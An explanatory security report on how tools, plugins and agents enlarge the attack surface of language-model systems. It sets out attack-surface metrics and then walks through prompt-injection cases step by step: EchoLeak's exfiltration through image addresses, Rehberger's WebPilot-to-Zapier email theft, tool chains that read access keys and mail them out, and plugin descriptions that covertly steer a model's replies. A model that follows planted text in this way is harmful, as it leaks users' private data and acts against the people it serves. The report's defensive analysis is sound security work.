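# How plugins, AI agents and new model designs widen the attack surface of language-model systems

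## What is an attack surface, and how can its growth be measured?

The attack surface of a computer system is the set of points where an attacker can do damage by sending data into the system (entry points) or receiving data from it (exit points). Security engineers have used the idea since the early 2000s, mostly to judge whether a new version of a program exposes more than the old one did. It applies just as well to systems built around language models, which in a few years have gained access to web pages, mailboxes, files, stored memories and cameras, and increasingly act without a person approving each step.

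### The parts of a language-model system

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a likely continuation, piece by piece. Its context is all the input it processes to produce its next output, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, the conversation so far, and any attached document.

On its own, a model only produces output for someone to read. A tool is a function outside the model that the model can request, such as running a search or sending an email. The developer describes the tool in the context. When the model outputs a request in the agreed format, ordinary software runs the function and places the result in the context alongside everything else. A plugin is a package, often made by a third party, that gives a model one or more tools. Many tools now connect to models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic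 introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A program that offers tools through MCP is called a tool server.

An agent is a system in which a model pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with tools. To arrange a meeting, an agent might read a calendar, look for a room, write to the participants and read their replies. Some agents also load skills, which are reusable folders of instructions and scripts for a kind of task.

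Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows an attacker's text as if it were an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text. For example, a visitor to a company's translation page might tell the model to write a limerick instead of translating. If the page returns a limerick, the visitor's text has overridden the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the text is inside material that the model reads for the user, such as a web page, an email or a tool's reply. The owner of a recipe site might add white text on a white background that asks any AI summarising the page to mention penguins. Someone who asks for a summary of the recipe then gets a remark about penguins as well. Here the user is the target and may never see the hidden text. Both forms work because the model receives instructions and data in the same context.

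### From a list of weak spots to a definition

Writers on security often leave the term "attack surface" undefined. In *Attack Surface Definitions*, Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues (2018) reviewed 644 works that used the term and found that 71% neither defined it nor cited a definition. The definitions they did find fell into six themes. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an attack surface broadly, as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, affect the system or take data out.

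Attempts to measure attack surface began at Microsoft, where Michael Howard listed 17 features of Windows that attackers were likely to exploit, among them open network sockets and enabled guest accounts. In 2003, *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, added three more and presented the score as a weighted count. An open socket counted 1.0. A service counted 0.4, plus 0.8 if it ran by default and 0.9 if it ran with administrator rights. Windows NT 4.0 with its web server enabled scored 598.3, which fell to 395.4 after the researchers followed Microsoft's security checklist. Machines locked down this way had escaped the Code Red worm, which is consistent with the scores but only anecdotal evidence for them.

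Compiling a list of this kind requires a history of attacks. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) replaces the list with a general rule to find every place where data crosses the system's boundary. This rule is the better starting point for a new kind of system because its record of attacks is short. The paper defines the attack surface as a triple ⟨M, C, I⟩.

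- M is the set of entry points and exit points. These are functions in the program (the 2007 report's word is "methods"). A function is a direct entry point if a user or another system passes data to it, if it reads a stored item from outside, or if it calls another system and receives a result. Functions that get such data second-hand, from elsewhere in the same program, are indirect entry points. Exit points follow the same pattern with the data flowing outwards.
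- C is the set of channels, the connections through which an attacker reaches the system, such as network sockets.
- I is the set of untrusted data items: files, cookies, database records and other stored things that the system reads or writes and that an attacker can also get at. An attacker who can write to a file that the program will later read has no need to contact the program at all.

In an email assistant, the function that fetches a web page is an entry point and the function that sends a message is an exit point. The network connection is a channel, and the mailbox is an untrusted data item because anyone can add a message to it.

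### The three sums

Merely counting these items would be misleading, because a function with full control of the machine is worth more to an attacker than one with few rights. Manadhata and colleagues therefore give each item a weight, its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker must spend before being able to use it. The measure consists of three separate sums:

**⟨ Σ damage/effort over M, Σ damage/effort over C, Σ damage/effort over I ⟩**

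A function's damage potential is the privilege it runs with, since an attacker who takes over the function gains that privilege. A channel's damage potential depends on its protocol, and a data item's depends on its type. Effort means the access rights the attacker must first acquire. The Sasser worm shows why effort belongs in the formula. It exploited a flaw in an interface that anyone could call in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Microsoft had restricted the same interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003, and the worm did not affect that version.

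The researchers applied the method to two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus, and two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD. For the mail servers, they assigned a damage potential of 5 to functions running as "root", the Unix account with full privileges, and 3 to functions running with an ordinary user's rights. They assigned an effort of 1 to reaching a function without logging in, and 3 to reaching it with a login. So each of the 56 entry and exit points in Courier that ran as root and needed no login contributed 5/1.

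| Program | Entry and exit points | Channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier (mail) | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus (mail) | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |
| ProFTPD (file transfer) | 312.99 | 1.00 | 18.90 |
| Wu-FTPD (file transfer) | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |

Neither mail server wins outright. Cyrus has the smaller surface in functions and in data, Courier in channels. An administrator who fears that an intruder will gain higher privileges should take Cyrus, and one who worries about open connections should take Courier. (Two of the published totals do not follow from the published counts and weights, which give about 474 for Courier's functions and 322 for ProFTPD's. The rankings stay the same.)

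The weights are a matter of judgement, so the researchers tested how much they affect the results by widening the gaps between successive levels of privilege and of access. Courier kept the larger surface in functions under almost every setting because it has many more entry and exit points. The file-transfer servers have nearly equal numbers, 107 and 109, and their ranking depended on the weights. Wu-FTPD always had the larger surface when the gaps between privilege levels were small, but ProFTPD always did when they were large. A ranking is therefore fairly robust when one system clearly has more entry and exit points, but when it depends on the weights it may only reflect the opinions of whoever chose them.

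Support for the method is moderate. Of twenty experienced system administrators, 95% agreed that functions and channels are the right things to measure, 85% agreed about data items, and 70% accepted the ratio of damage to effort as a sign of how likely an attack is. In 110 Microsoft security bulletins, flaws in functions with higher privilege tended to be rated more severe, and flaws that required more access tended to be rated less severe. But Manadhata and colleagues did not check their totals for the four servers against actual attacks.

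### A worked example: the mail assistant

A common claim about agents is that more capability means more exposure. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025), for instance, states that expanding what a single agent can do directly increases its attack surface. A small calculation shows how this happens and why the increase can be larger than the list of new features suggests.

In this example, an assistant starts as a plain chatbot and gains three abilities, one at a time. All the weights are invented. The sum covers only entry points and rests on the assumption that text arriving through any of them can reach the assistant's most powerful tool.

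| Stage | Damage potential | Effort at each entry point | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | 1 | chat 3 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Web reading added | 1 | chat 3, web 1 | 1/3 + 1/1 = 1.33 |
| Mail sending added | 4 | chat 3, web 1 | 4/3 + 4/1 = 5.33 |
| Mail reading added | 4 | chat 3, web 1, mail 1 | 4/3 + 4/1 + 4/1 = 9.33 |

The chat window has an effort of 3 because an outsider must either steal the user's password or persuade the user to paste in a prepared text. Web pages and emails have an effort of 1 because putting up a page or sending an email takes almost no work. Damage potential is 1 when the worst outcome is a misleading answer. It rises to 4 once the assistant can send messages in the user's name, which could include any private material in its context.

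The third row is the important one because the total quadruples from the row above without any new entry points. The added tool sends mail and lets in no new text from strangers, but a web page that could previously only spoil an answer can now cause the system to send an email. Under the stated assumption, the total is the damage potential D multiplied by the sum of 1/effort over all entry points. A new input adds one term to that sum, while a more powerful action raises D, which multiplies every term.

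For the same reason, reviewing features one at a time gives too low a figure. Adding web reading alone to the chatbot raises the sum by 1, and adding mail sending alone also raises it by 1, from 1/3 to 4/3. Adding both raises it by 5. The extra 3 comes from the path between the two features, from a stranger's page to the user's outbox. A team that approves the features at different times may never review that path.

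On the 2007 measure, a function in ordinary software keeps its weight whatever else the developers add to the program. In Courier, for example, a function that runs with a normal user's rights has damage potential 3 and effort 3, so its weight stays at 1. For language-model systems, the assumption of a shared path has a technical basis. *PACE* (2026), a paper on controlling agents' use of tools, points out that an agent processes outside text in the same context that produces its actions, so something it reads can redirect what it does. The assumption still describes a worst case. If the surrounding software withheld the sending tool whenever a web page was in the context, the web's term would drop from 4 to 1 and the final total from 9.33 to 6.33. This would apply least privilege, the principle of giving a component only the access its task needs.

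*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) defines an agent's attack surface at each step of a task as the number of medium- and high-risk tools visible to it. A second measure counts only those the agent lacks the required authorisation to use, and a weighted version gives more weight to a money transfer than to a calendar entry. An agent that could see no tools would get a perfect score but be unable to act, so the paper also reports how often the tool needed next was visible and how many tasks failed because filtering had hidden a legitimate tool.

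This count is easy to take while an agent runs and can change from step to step, but it can miss growth on the input side. If reading counts as low risk and sending as high, the mail assistant scores 0, 0, 1 and 1 over the four stages. The score does not rise at the last stage, even though that stage opens the mailbox to anyone with an email address.

### What a large or small surface does not establish

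Manadhata and colleagues note that a large attack surface does not mean that a system has many vulnerabilities. If flaws exist, though, a larger surface should let an attacker exploit them with less effort and to greater effect. The relevant flaw in the mail assistant is the model's tendency to follow planted text, and the sum is 9.33 whether the model does so on every second attempt or on one in a thousand. That difference has to be measured with the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the attack surface of agents, therefore calls for continuous measurement with metrics that take the attacker into account.

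Attackers may exploit only a small share of the vulnerabilities available to them. In 2014, *Some Vulnerabilities Are Different Than Others*, by Nayak, Marino and colleagues, examined nearly 300 million reports from security software on more than six million computers. Attackers had exploited only 15% of the publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in Windows, Internet Explorer, Microsoft Office and Adobe Reader combined, and no more than 35% in any one of these products. The paper objected that nobody had validated attack-surface metrics on machines in real use. It proposed measuring the "exercised" attack surface instead, which is the number of distinct vulnerabilities that attackers try to exploit on a given computer in a given month. This measure describes past attacks well, but *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) argues that attackers may later turn to a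 part of the surface they have so far left alone. This is a serious reservation for agents, because many of their entry points are new and a lack of recorded attacks may only mean that few people have tried yet.

Attack surface scores can be compared only between similar systems, such as two versions of one program or two programs that do the same job. Howard and colleagues warn against scoring Windows against Linux because their openings and likely attackers differ. By the same reasoning, a mail assistant's score of 9.33 can be compared with the 5.33 of its previous version, but not with a coding agent's score. Howard and colleagues add that a score applies to only one configuration. A system that ships with its features off has a small attack surface only until its owner turns them on, and an assistant has no fixed attack surface if its user can install plugins at will.

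The metric covers only attacks in which someone sends data into the system or receives data the system sends out. It therefore also leaves out side channels, which are leaks through timing, size or another by-product of a computation.

Finally, a smaller attack surface is not always safer. A security component also takes in data from outside, so adding one can enlarge the surface while making the system safer, as Nayak and colleagues observe. Conversely, Pendleton and colleagues note that uninstalling security software shrinks the surface without necessarily improving security. The same would apply to a filter that scans incoming mail for planted instructions. It processes every hostile message, so it counts as an entry point, and removing it would lower the total.

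Some field evidence suggests that added barriers help. *Exploited Vulnerabilities and Exercised Attack Surfaces* (Dumitraș, 2014), a co-author's summary of the same study, reports that the share of vulnerabilities that were exploited fell notably after the release of Internet Explorer 7 and of Adobe Reader 10. Both releases introduced a sandbox, a layer that confines malicious code. Internet Explorer 7 also dropped several old technologies to reduce its attack surface, so its improvement cannot be credited to the sandbox alone.

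## Why does giving a language model tools open new ways in?

The calculations for the mail assistant assumed that text arriving through any entry point can reach the most powerful tool. A language model with tools might send an email because a sentence in its input asks for one, whereas ordinary programs, such as spreadsheets, rarely act on text in this way. The difference comes partly from how the model takes in text and partly from what the surrounding software does with its output.

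### One sequence, and an output that acts

Suppose a programmer asks an assistant for the latest problem report on a software project. The model receives the instructions from the assistant's developer, the tool descriptions and the programmer's question as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. When the model requests the report from the project's issue tracker, the report's text joins the same sequence, and the model continues from all of it.

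*Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide for software engineers, describes such a conversation as one document that keeps growing. If a stranger wrote the report and included a request to post the project's private keys on a public website, that request becomes part of the document. The model's next output may be a tool call that posts the keys, and the software will run it unless something stops it.

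Developers label each part of a language model's input with role tags such as "system", "user" and "tool", and model makers train their models to treat a tool's result as information, not as a command. But the tags are in the same sequence as the rest of the input, and how much they influence the model depends on what it has learned.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to recognise, from a model's internal activity, which tag surrounded a token. They then put user messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags. Despite the tool tags, the classifiers gave "user" a probability of 76% to 88% across four models, because the text was phrased the way users write.

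In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the researchers kept the planted command fixed and varied only the words around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered as least user-like and 70% of the time when it registered as most user-like. The classifiers covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the same mechanism is likely but unproven in the largest commercial models.

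A chatbot without tools also has this weakness, but tools bring in text written by strangers and allow a bad output to lead to an action.

### The first systematic account

Until 2023, most work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. They classified its delivery methods (such as a web page found by a search, an email, or a snippet the user copies and pastes) and its possible harms, which range from data theft and fraud to false summaries and loss of service.

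The researchers built a test chat application on GPT-4 with search, email, an address book and a memory, and also attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat and the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot. In one Bing session, planted text instructed the chatbot to find out the user's real name. The chatbot asked friendly questions about the user's work, obtained a name and offered a link to a "secret online community", with the name encoded in the address. The planted text had specified none of these tactics. In the test application, a hostile email led the model to forward it to the user's contacts, where other assistants might read it. Bing's filter blocked certain prompts when a user typed them but not when they came from a web page.

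These demonstrations show only that the attacks can work. The tools in the synthetic application returned prepared material, and the paper gives no success rates. The attack on code completion was much less effective inside larger programs.

### Testing the lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", gives a rule of thumb in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025): access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally are dangerous in combination. Models follow instructions in what they read, whoever wrote them, and nobody knows a completely reliable way to prevent this. An attacker whose text reaches a model with all three capabilities can therefore get it to send them private data. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, which is the idea behind several defences ("What reduces the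 exposure, and at what cost?").

The three conditions are useful because a user can check them without knowing anything about the model, although as an account of data theft they are close to a truism, since any theft needs a way in, something to take and a way out. But a list of installed tools is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. In the session above, Bing Chat had no private file containing the journalist's name; the user supplied it. The way out can be just as easy to miss, such as a link for the user to click or an image that loads automatically from an address containing the stolen data.

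Tricking a system that has all three is now harder than when Willison wrote that an attacker can "easily" do it. In a public challenge that Willison (2026) describes in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts by email to extract a secret from a test assistant, and none succeeded.

The larger gap in the trifecta is that it covers theft and little else. Several other harms need less, or need something that is not among the three:

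| Harm | What the system needs besides the attacker's text |
|---|---|
| False or slanted summary | Nothing |
| Deleted or altered files | Permission to change files |
| Spam sent from the user's account | A way to send messages |
| Theft of private data | Access to the data and a way to send it out |

An agent with no connection to the outside world can still wipe a folder if it reads a hostile document and has permission to delete. Attackers can also use an agent's permissions to take over accounts. Willison relays reports from June 2026 that hackers did this to prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to attach a new email address to them. The attackers typed the request themselves, so this was hardly prompt injection, but it shows how much damage a single permitted change can do without any private document leaving the system.

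Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the conditions to cover such cases. Under it, an unsupervised agent should meet at most two of three conditions in a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. "Changing state" means altering anything that lasts, such as a file, a booking or an account. Deleting a company's records meets all three of these conditions, but only one or two of those on Willison's list.

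Even so, some pairs remain harmful. Willison, writing as simonw in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), objected that combining untrusted input with the power to change state can do damage even without access to private data, although Meta's diagram marked that pair as safe. For instance, an agent that fills in forms on arbitrary websites could post spam or vandalise a public wiki. Meta concedes that an agent following the rule can still give misinformation in its answers. Both lists are therefore best read as warnings about the worst outcomes, since a system that passes the check can still be unsafe.

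### Why the paths multiply

Every attack of this type combines a source that the attacker can write to with an action the attacker wants, so the number of possible paths is the number of sources multiplied by the number of actions. An assistant that reads web pages, incoming mail and shared documents, and that can send mail and request web addresses, has three sources and two outward actions, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 paths. A connector that reads tickets and posts comments in a project tracker adds one source and one action, which raises the total to 4 × 3 = 12 paths.

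A security review of the tracker connector alone would find only one of the six new paths, the one from the tracker's tickets to its comments. Two of the others run from its tickets to the existing outward actions, and three run from the existing sources to its comments.

To steal data, an attack must also pass through a store of private data. With two such stores, the original assistant has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 routes. If the new connector also opens a private store, the number rises to 4 × 3 × 3 = 36. The GitHub tool server that Willison discusses was such a connector. It could read both private code and public problem reports, which anyone can file, and it could publish proposed changes, so it contained a complete route on its own.

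Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, examined how common the ingredients of an attack that chains tools together are. In their example, a user asks an assistant for recent posts about a conference, and one tool fetches them. Text planted in one post leads the assistant to use a file tool to read a configuration file containing access keys, then an email tool to send the contents to the attacker. None of the three tools is malicious, and each works as described. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that every tool in such a chain may comply fully with security policy.

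Zhao and colleagues examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public tool servers and found 1,062 tools (8.7%) that could serve in an attack of this kind, spread across 370 servers (27.2%). An attacker can use a combination of these tools only if they are installed together, the model follows the planted text and no other software blocks the sequence. The number of possible combinations is therefore an upper limit on the routes open to an attacker. It is a more exact measure of a defender's work, because a defender has to consider every combination.

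### EchoLeak: from an email to a possible leak

The best-documented case in a major product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot with the official identifier CVE-2025-32711. Copilot answers employees' questions with material that it retrieves from their organisation's mail, files and chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send them an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the account of Aim Labs, the research group that found the flaw:

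1. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions. They read like instructions to the employee, and Microsoft's filter for planted prompts lets the message through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about some routine office matter. The email covers many such subjects, so Copilot's search retrieves it as relevant.
3. The email now stands in the context beside internal material. Following it, the model selects the most sensitive item it can find and writes that item into the web address of an image in its answer.
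4. The employee's browser loads images automatically. Microsoft had restricted the sites from which they could come, but one of its own permitted services would fetch content from elsewhere. The request therefore reaches the attacker's server with the data in it.

The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the victim does not have to open a link or approve anything, though someone must still ask Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email. Anything in Copilot's context could have leaked, including the chat history and retrieved files.

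Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Ravia, a company that sells protection against the attack, also says that no administrator's setting could have prevented it. The claim is plausible because each step of the attack either used a feature that was working as intended or got past a defence that Microsoft itself ran.

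EchoLeak has all three parts of the trifecta, but the data left Copilot through the display of an image rather than a tool for sending messages. Someone who listed only the assistant's tools would have missed this exit. In May 2026 Willison described the same exit in another Microsoft product, Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Such a message can leak data when the user opens it, because an image in it contacts an outside server.

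### What is new about this?

Programs have misused their permissions on behalf of users for decades. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case. At a computing company called Tymshare, a compiler (a program that translates other programs) had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the records.

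Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler held authority from both the company and the user and could not keep the two apart. He proposed using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file without already having one.

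An assistant that reads a stranger's email and then sends mail with its owner's permissions is a confused deputy in this sense, but its two authorities are harder to separate than the compiler's. The compiler wrote statistics and debugging output in separate operations, so a programmer could attach a different permission to each. A model computes its request to send an email from the entire context, and nothing in the request records whose words led to it.

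Prompt injection more closely resembles SQL injection, after which Willison named it. Many websites build a database command by inserting a visitor's text into a line of SQL, the language of databases. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change the command. The reliable defence is the parameterised query, in which the program fixes the command and supplies the visitor's text separately as a value. The database then never interprets that text as a command.

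Willison sees the same underlying problem in SQL injection and prompt injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that an equivalent fix is coming. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the Centre in December 2025, David C argues that databases distinguish commands from values internally, and parameterised queries enforce that distinction. A language model has no such distinction because it only predicts the next token. Training, filters and labels try to add one, but prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to limit what a deceived model can do. If the remaining risk is intolerable, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

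*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) builds part of the distinction between instructions and data into the model. Normally a word enters the computation as the same list of numbers whether it belongs to an instruction or to a document. *ASIDE* rotates the numbers for every token of data, so the two differ from the first layer on. Without any training on attacks, this reduced the average success rate of indirect injections from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test set and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The lack of a distinction is therefore a feature of current designs that engineers can change. But the model still has to learn what the rotation means, and the application must know beforehand which text is data. The results also fall far short of the guarantee that a parameterised query gives.

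That last condition is hard for agents to meet. A database never has a good reason to execute what a visitor types into a surname field, but a programmer may well tell an agent to follow the steps in a bug report. The agent then has to follow some of a stranger's instructions and ignore others, and it can't tell which from a label marking the report as data.

Attacks can also work without giving the model malicious instructions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people with pretexts and false information. In August 2026 Willison wrote about an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on the coding agent Claude Code. The agent downloaded an archive, unpacked it and ran ordinary code, which loaded a hostile file from the archive. A reader pointed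 out to Willison that the model had never followed a malicious instruction. It had acted on a false picture of its surroundings, which separating instructions from data would not have corrected.

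## What did the first chatbot plugins expose?

OpenAI released plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023, giving outside companies their first way to act inside the chatbot. The system lasted about a year, and OpenAI has since replaced it more than once. Security researchers learned a lot from it because anyone could download and read the files that described each plugin.

### How a 2023 plugin worked

A plugin consisted of two text files and a server that the developer ran. The first file, the manifest, gave the plugin's name, login method and two descriptions of its purpose, one for people and one for the model. The second file, the API specification, listed the server's functions and the data each one needed. The travel site Kayak, for instance, offered a flight search and explained in plain English that "origin" meant where the flight starts.

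Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, trace a request through the system:

1. The user installs a plugin from OpenAI's store and enables it for a conversation.
2. ChatGPT's software places the description for the model, along with the list of functions, in the context.
3. The user asks for something, such as a flight to Lisbon.
4. The model compares the request with the descriptions and chooses a plugin, or none.
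5. The model fills in the data that the function needs, and OpenAI's platform sends it to the developer's server. The platform may add details that the user did not type, such as a country and state.
6. The server returns a response, which the model reads and rewrites for the user.

Each plugin therefore added two entry points, the description and the response, and one exit point, the request. The description entered the context before the user asked for anything and stayed there even if the model never called the plugin.

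Users browsing the plugin store saw only the description written for them, which could differ from the one written for the model. The user description of the shopping plugin Tira identified it as a seller of beauty products, but the model description left this out. ChatGPT then sent it requests for groceries.

OpenAI could review the two files, but the code ran on the developer's machine, where it could change at any time. OpenAI's policy was to remove plugins that changed. According to Iqbal and colleagues, a single reviewer handled all the published plugins.

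### What the store contained

Iqbal and colleagues collected the files of 268 plugins from the store on 6 June 2023 and added a few more over the following weeks. They listed possible attacks, read the files by hand, and installed any plugin that looked capable of one of the attacks. They sorted the threats by the two parties involved and counted the plugins that showed each capability.

| Parties | Attacker's goal | Plugins |
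|---|---|---|
| Plugin and user | Manipulate users | 37 |
| | Harvest user data | 35 |
| | Take over a user's account | 27 |
| | Take over a user's machine | 2 |
| | Refuse service to users | 2 |
| | Flood a plugin with requests (by users) | 1 |
| Plugin and platform | Take over the model or the session | 6 |
| | Divert or fake a plugin's work (by the platform) | 1 |
| | Pollute the model's training data | 1 |
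| Plugin and plugin | Capture requests on a whole topic | 14 |
| | Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| | Influence requests to another plugin | 2 |

The paper gives no count for four other goals, including plugins favouring their business partners. One plugin can appear in several rows, so the sum of the figures is not the number of risky plugins. The largest figure, 37, is about one plugin in seven.

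The two plugins in the "machine" row managed remote servers for software developers. ChatSSHPlug asked users for their server password or private key. AutoInfra1 asked them to add its key to the server's list of authorised users and then give it the server's address. Either way, the plugin's developer, or anyone who broke into the developer's systems, could log in and take full control of the server.

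The Upskillr plugin appeared in the store twice, with identical files but different hosts. One host was upskillr.ai, whose website matched the plugin's purpose, and the other was bestviewsreviews.com. A user who picked the wrong entry would have sent their data to a stranger. The researchers got no response from the bestviewsreviews.com server and could not establish whether its owner meant any harm.

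AMZPRO, a plugin that helped sellers write product descriptions for Amazon, affected ChatGPT's replies solely through the text describing it to the model, which included an instruction to always reply in English. ChatGPT normally answered in the language of the question, but with AMZPRO enabled it answered an Urdu question in English without calling the plugin. The effect lasted for the rest of the session. The instruction was harmless, but it showed that any enabled plugin could steer the whole conversation. Tool servers later had the same problem ("How can a tool's description turn an assistant against its user?").

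A plugin's description could also determine which company got the user's business. Expedia's description included an instruction, partly in capitals, to use Expedia for any travel question. When the researchers enabled it alongside two rival travel plugins, ChatGPT sent their questions to Expedia without asking which plugin they preferred.

Iqbal and colleagues stress that they looked for potential harm, which could come from bugs, careless design or the limits of the platform, and their findings do not prove malice. Some of the exposure was inherent in the service. For example, a plugin called PDF Exporter received the user's conversation, including a password in the researchers' test, because it turned conversations into PDF files. The counts indicate how far users had to trust plugin developers, but they don't measure how many developers abused that trust.

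OpenAI thanked the researchers but replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers disagreed, saying that users, plugins and the platform were all at risk. The dispute may partly be about scope, since the most common issues concern harm to users, and a plugin can collect a user's passwords without affecting OpenAI's systems. But scope would not explain the disagreement over the six plugins that could take over a session. One plugin developer had also reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and OpenAI had not fixed it.

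### A web page that operates another plugin

By the time Iqbal and colleagues collected their sample, Johann Rehberger had already shown that an outsider could attack ChatGPT's users through plugins that were not hostile at all. In May 2023 Rehberger had ChatGPT read a web page, and text on the page made it call the Expedia plugin and search for flights. The next step was to find a plugin with access to something private. Zapier, which links ChatGPT to a user's email, files and work chat, was a good candidate. Rehberger lays out the attack in *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, on the blog Embrace The Red:

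1. The victim asks ChatGPT to open a web page with WebPilot, a browsing plugin. The page contains the attacker's instructions.
2. ChatGPT follows them and calls Zapier to fetch the victim's latest email.
3. It summarises the email and adds the summary to a web address on the attacker's server.
4. It calls WebPilot again to open that address, which delivers the summary to the attacker.

In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison called this attack the first working proof of concept he had seen for stealing private data through ChatGPT plugins. The attack had all three parts of the later "lethal trifecta". WebPilot brought in untrusted web content and provided a way to send data out, and Zapier gave access to the private data.

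Rehberger named the technique cross-plugin request forgery, after cross-site request forgery, a well-known browser attack. In that attack, a hostile page makes the visitor's browser send a command to another site, such as an instruction to change a router's settings. The browser attack is mainly dangerous for requests that change something. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* points out that with ChatGPT, reading data was dangerous too, because the model had several ways to pass on what it had read.

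Zapier quickly added a confirmation step that required the user to be logged in. A plain link in the chat would not have been enough, since the attacker's text could have told ChatGPT to open it. But this fixed only Zapier's plugin. In Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, Rehberger counted 445 approved plugins, 51 of which used OAuth, a standard that lets one service act on a user's account at another. Rehberger tested a few of the 51 and found more that were vulnerable to the attack. Through one of them, Chat with Code, a web page could steal a programmer's private code and make all their private GitHub projects public. OpenAI removed that plugin from the store.

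Some plugins also had ordinary login flaws that did not involve deceiving the model. The security firm Salt Labs found one in PluginLab, a framework that many developers used to build plugins. The flaw let an attacker into a victim's accounts on connected sites without any action by the victim, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT 0-click plugin exploit risked leak of private GitHub repos*.

### Model output that runs as a command

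Developers were meanwhile building plugins into their own applications, often with LangChain, an open-source library for connecting language models to other software. *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*, from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes serious flaws that the company's security testers confirmed in three LangChain plugins in 2023. Each plugin turned a user's question into a prompt and passed the model's output to a more powerful program.

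- The mathematics plugin had the model translate a word problem into Python code, then ran the code. A user who asked the model to copy out a program, instead of posing a problem, could run that program on the application's server. The flaw received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.
- The web-request plugin had the model compose a request to a particular online service. A user could redirect the request to another address, possibly one that only the application's server could reach.
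- The database plugin had the model write a query in SQL. A user could have it write a different one.

A parameterised query does not help much in the third case, because the model writes the whole command and not just a value within it.

These flaws put only applications that used the three plugins at risk, and the plugins seem to have served mostly as examples of what LangChain could do. But repairs were slow. A member of the public reported the mathematics flaw on 30 January 2023, and NVIDIA requested an official identifier for it at the end of March because LangChain had not yet dealt with it. LangChain later fixed the exploit and moved all three plugins out of its core library.

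NVIDIA advises developers to treat everything a model produces as potentially hostile, and to run each call with the lowest privilege held by anyone whose text is in the prompt. Once the prompt includes a stranger's web page, for example, the next call should have only that stranger's privileges. NVIDIA also recommends that plugins requiring authorisation generally not run after any other plugin. This rule would have stopped Rehberger's attack, in which Zapier ran after WebPilot. It would also stop an assistant from looking up a restaurant and emailing the address to a friend, which is the sort of task people install plugins for.

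### What became of "insecure plugin design"

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes ranked lists of common security weaknesses. Its first list for language-model applications, from August 2023, ranked "Insecure Plugin Design" (*LLM07*) seventh. This category covers plugins that accept free text from the model without checking it, or that carry out requests without checking who is entitled to make them. Its examples include plugins that accept raw SQL or program code, as two of the LangChain plugins did, and plugins that treat all the model's output as the user's own words, as Zapier's did before the repair.

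The category covered mistakes by a plugin's own developers. OWASP covered the risks of using other people's plugins in a separate entry on supply chains, which would have included a hostile copy of Upskillr.

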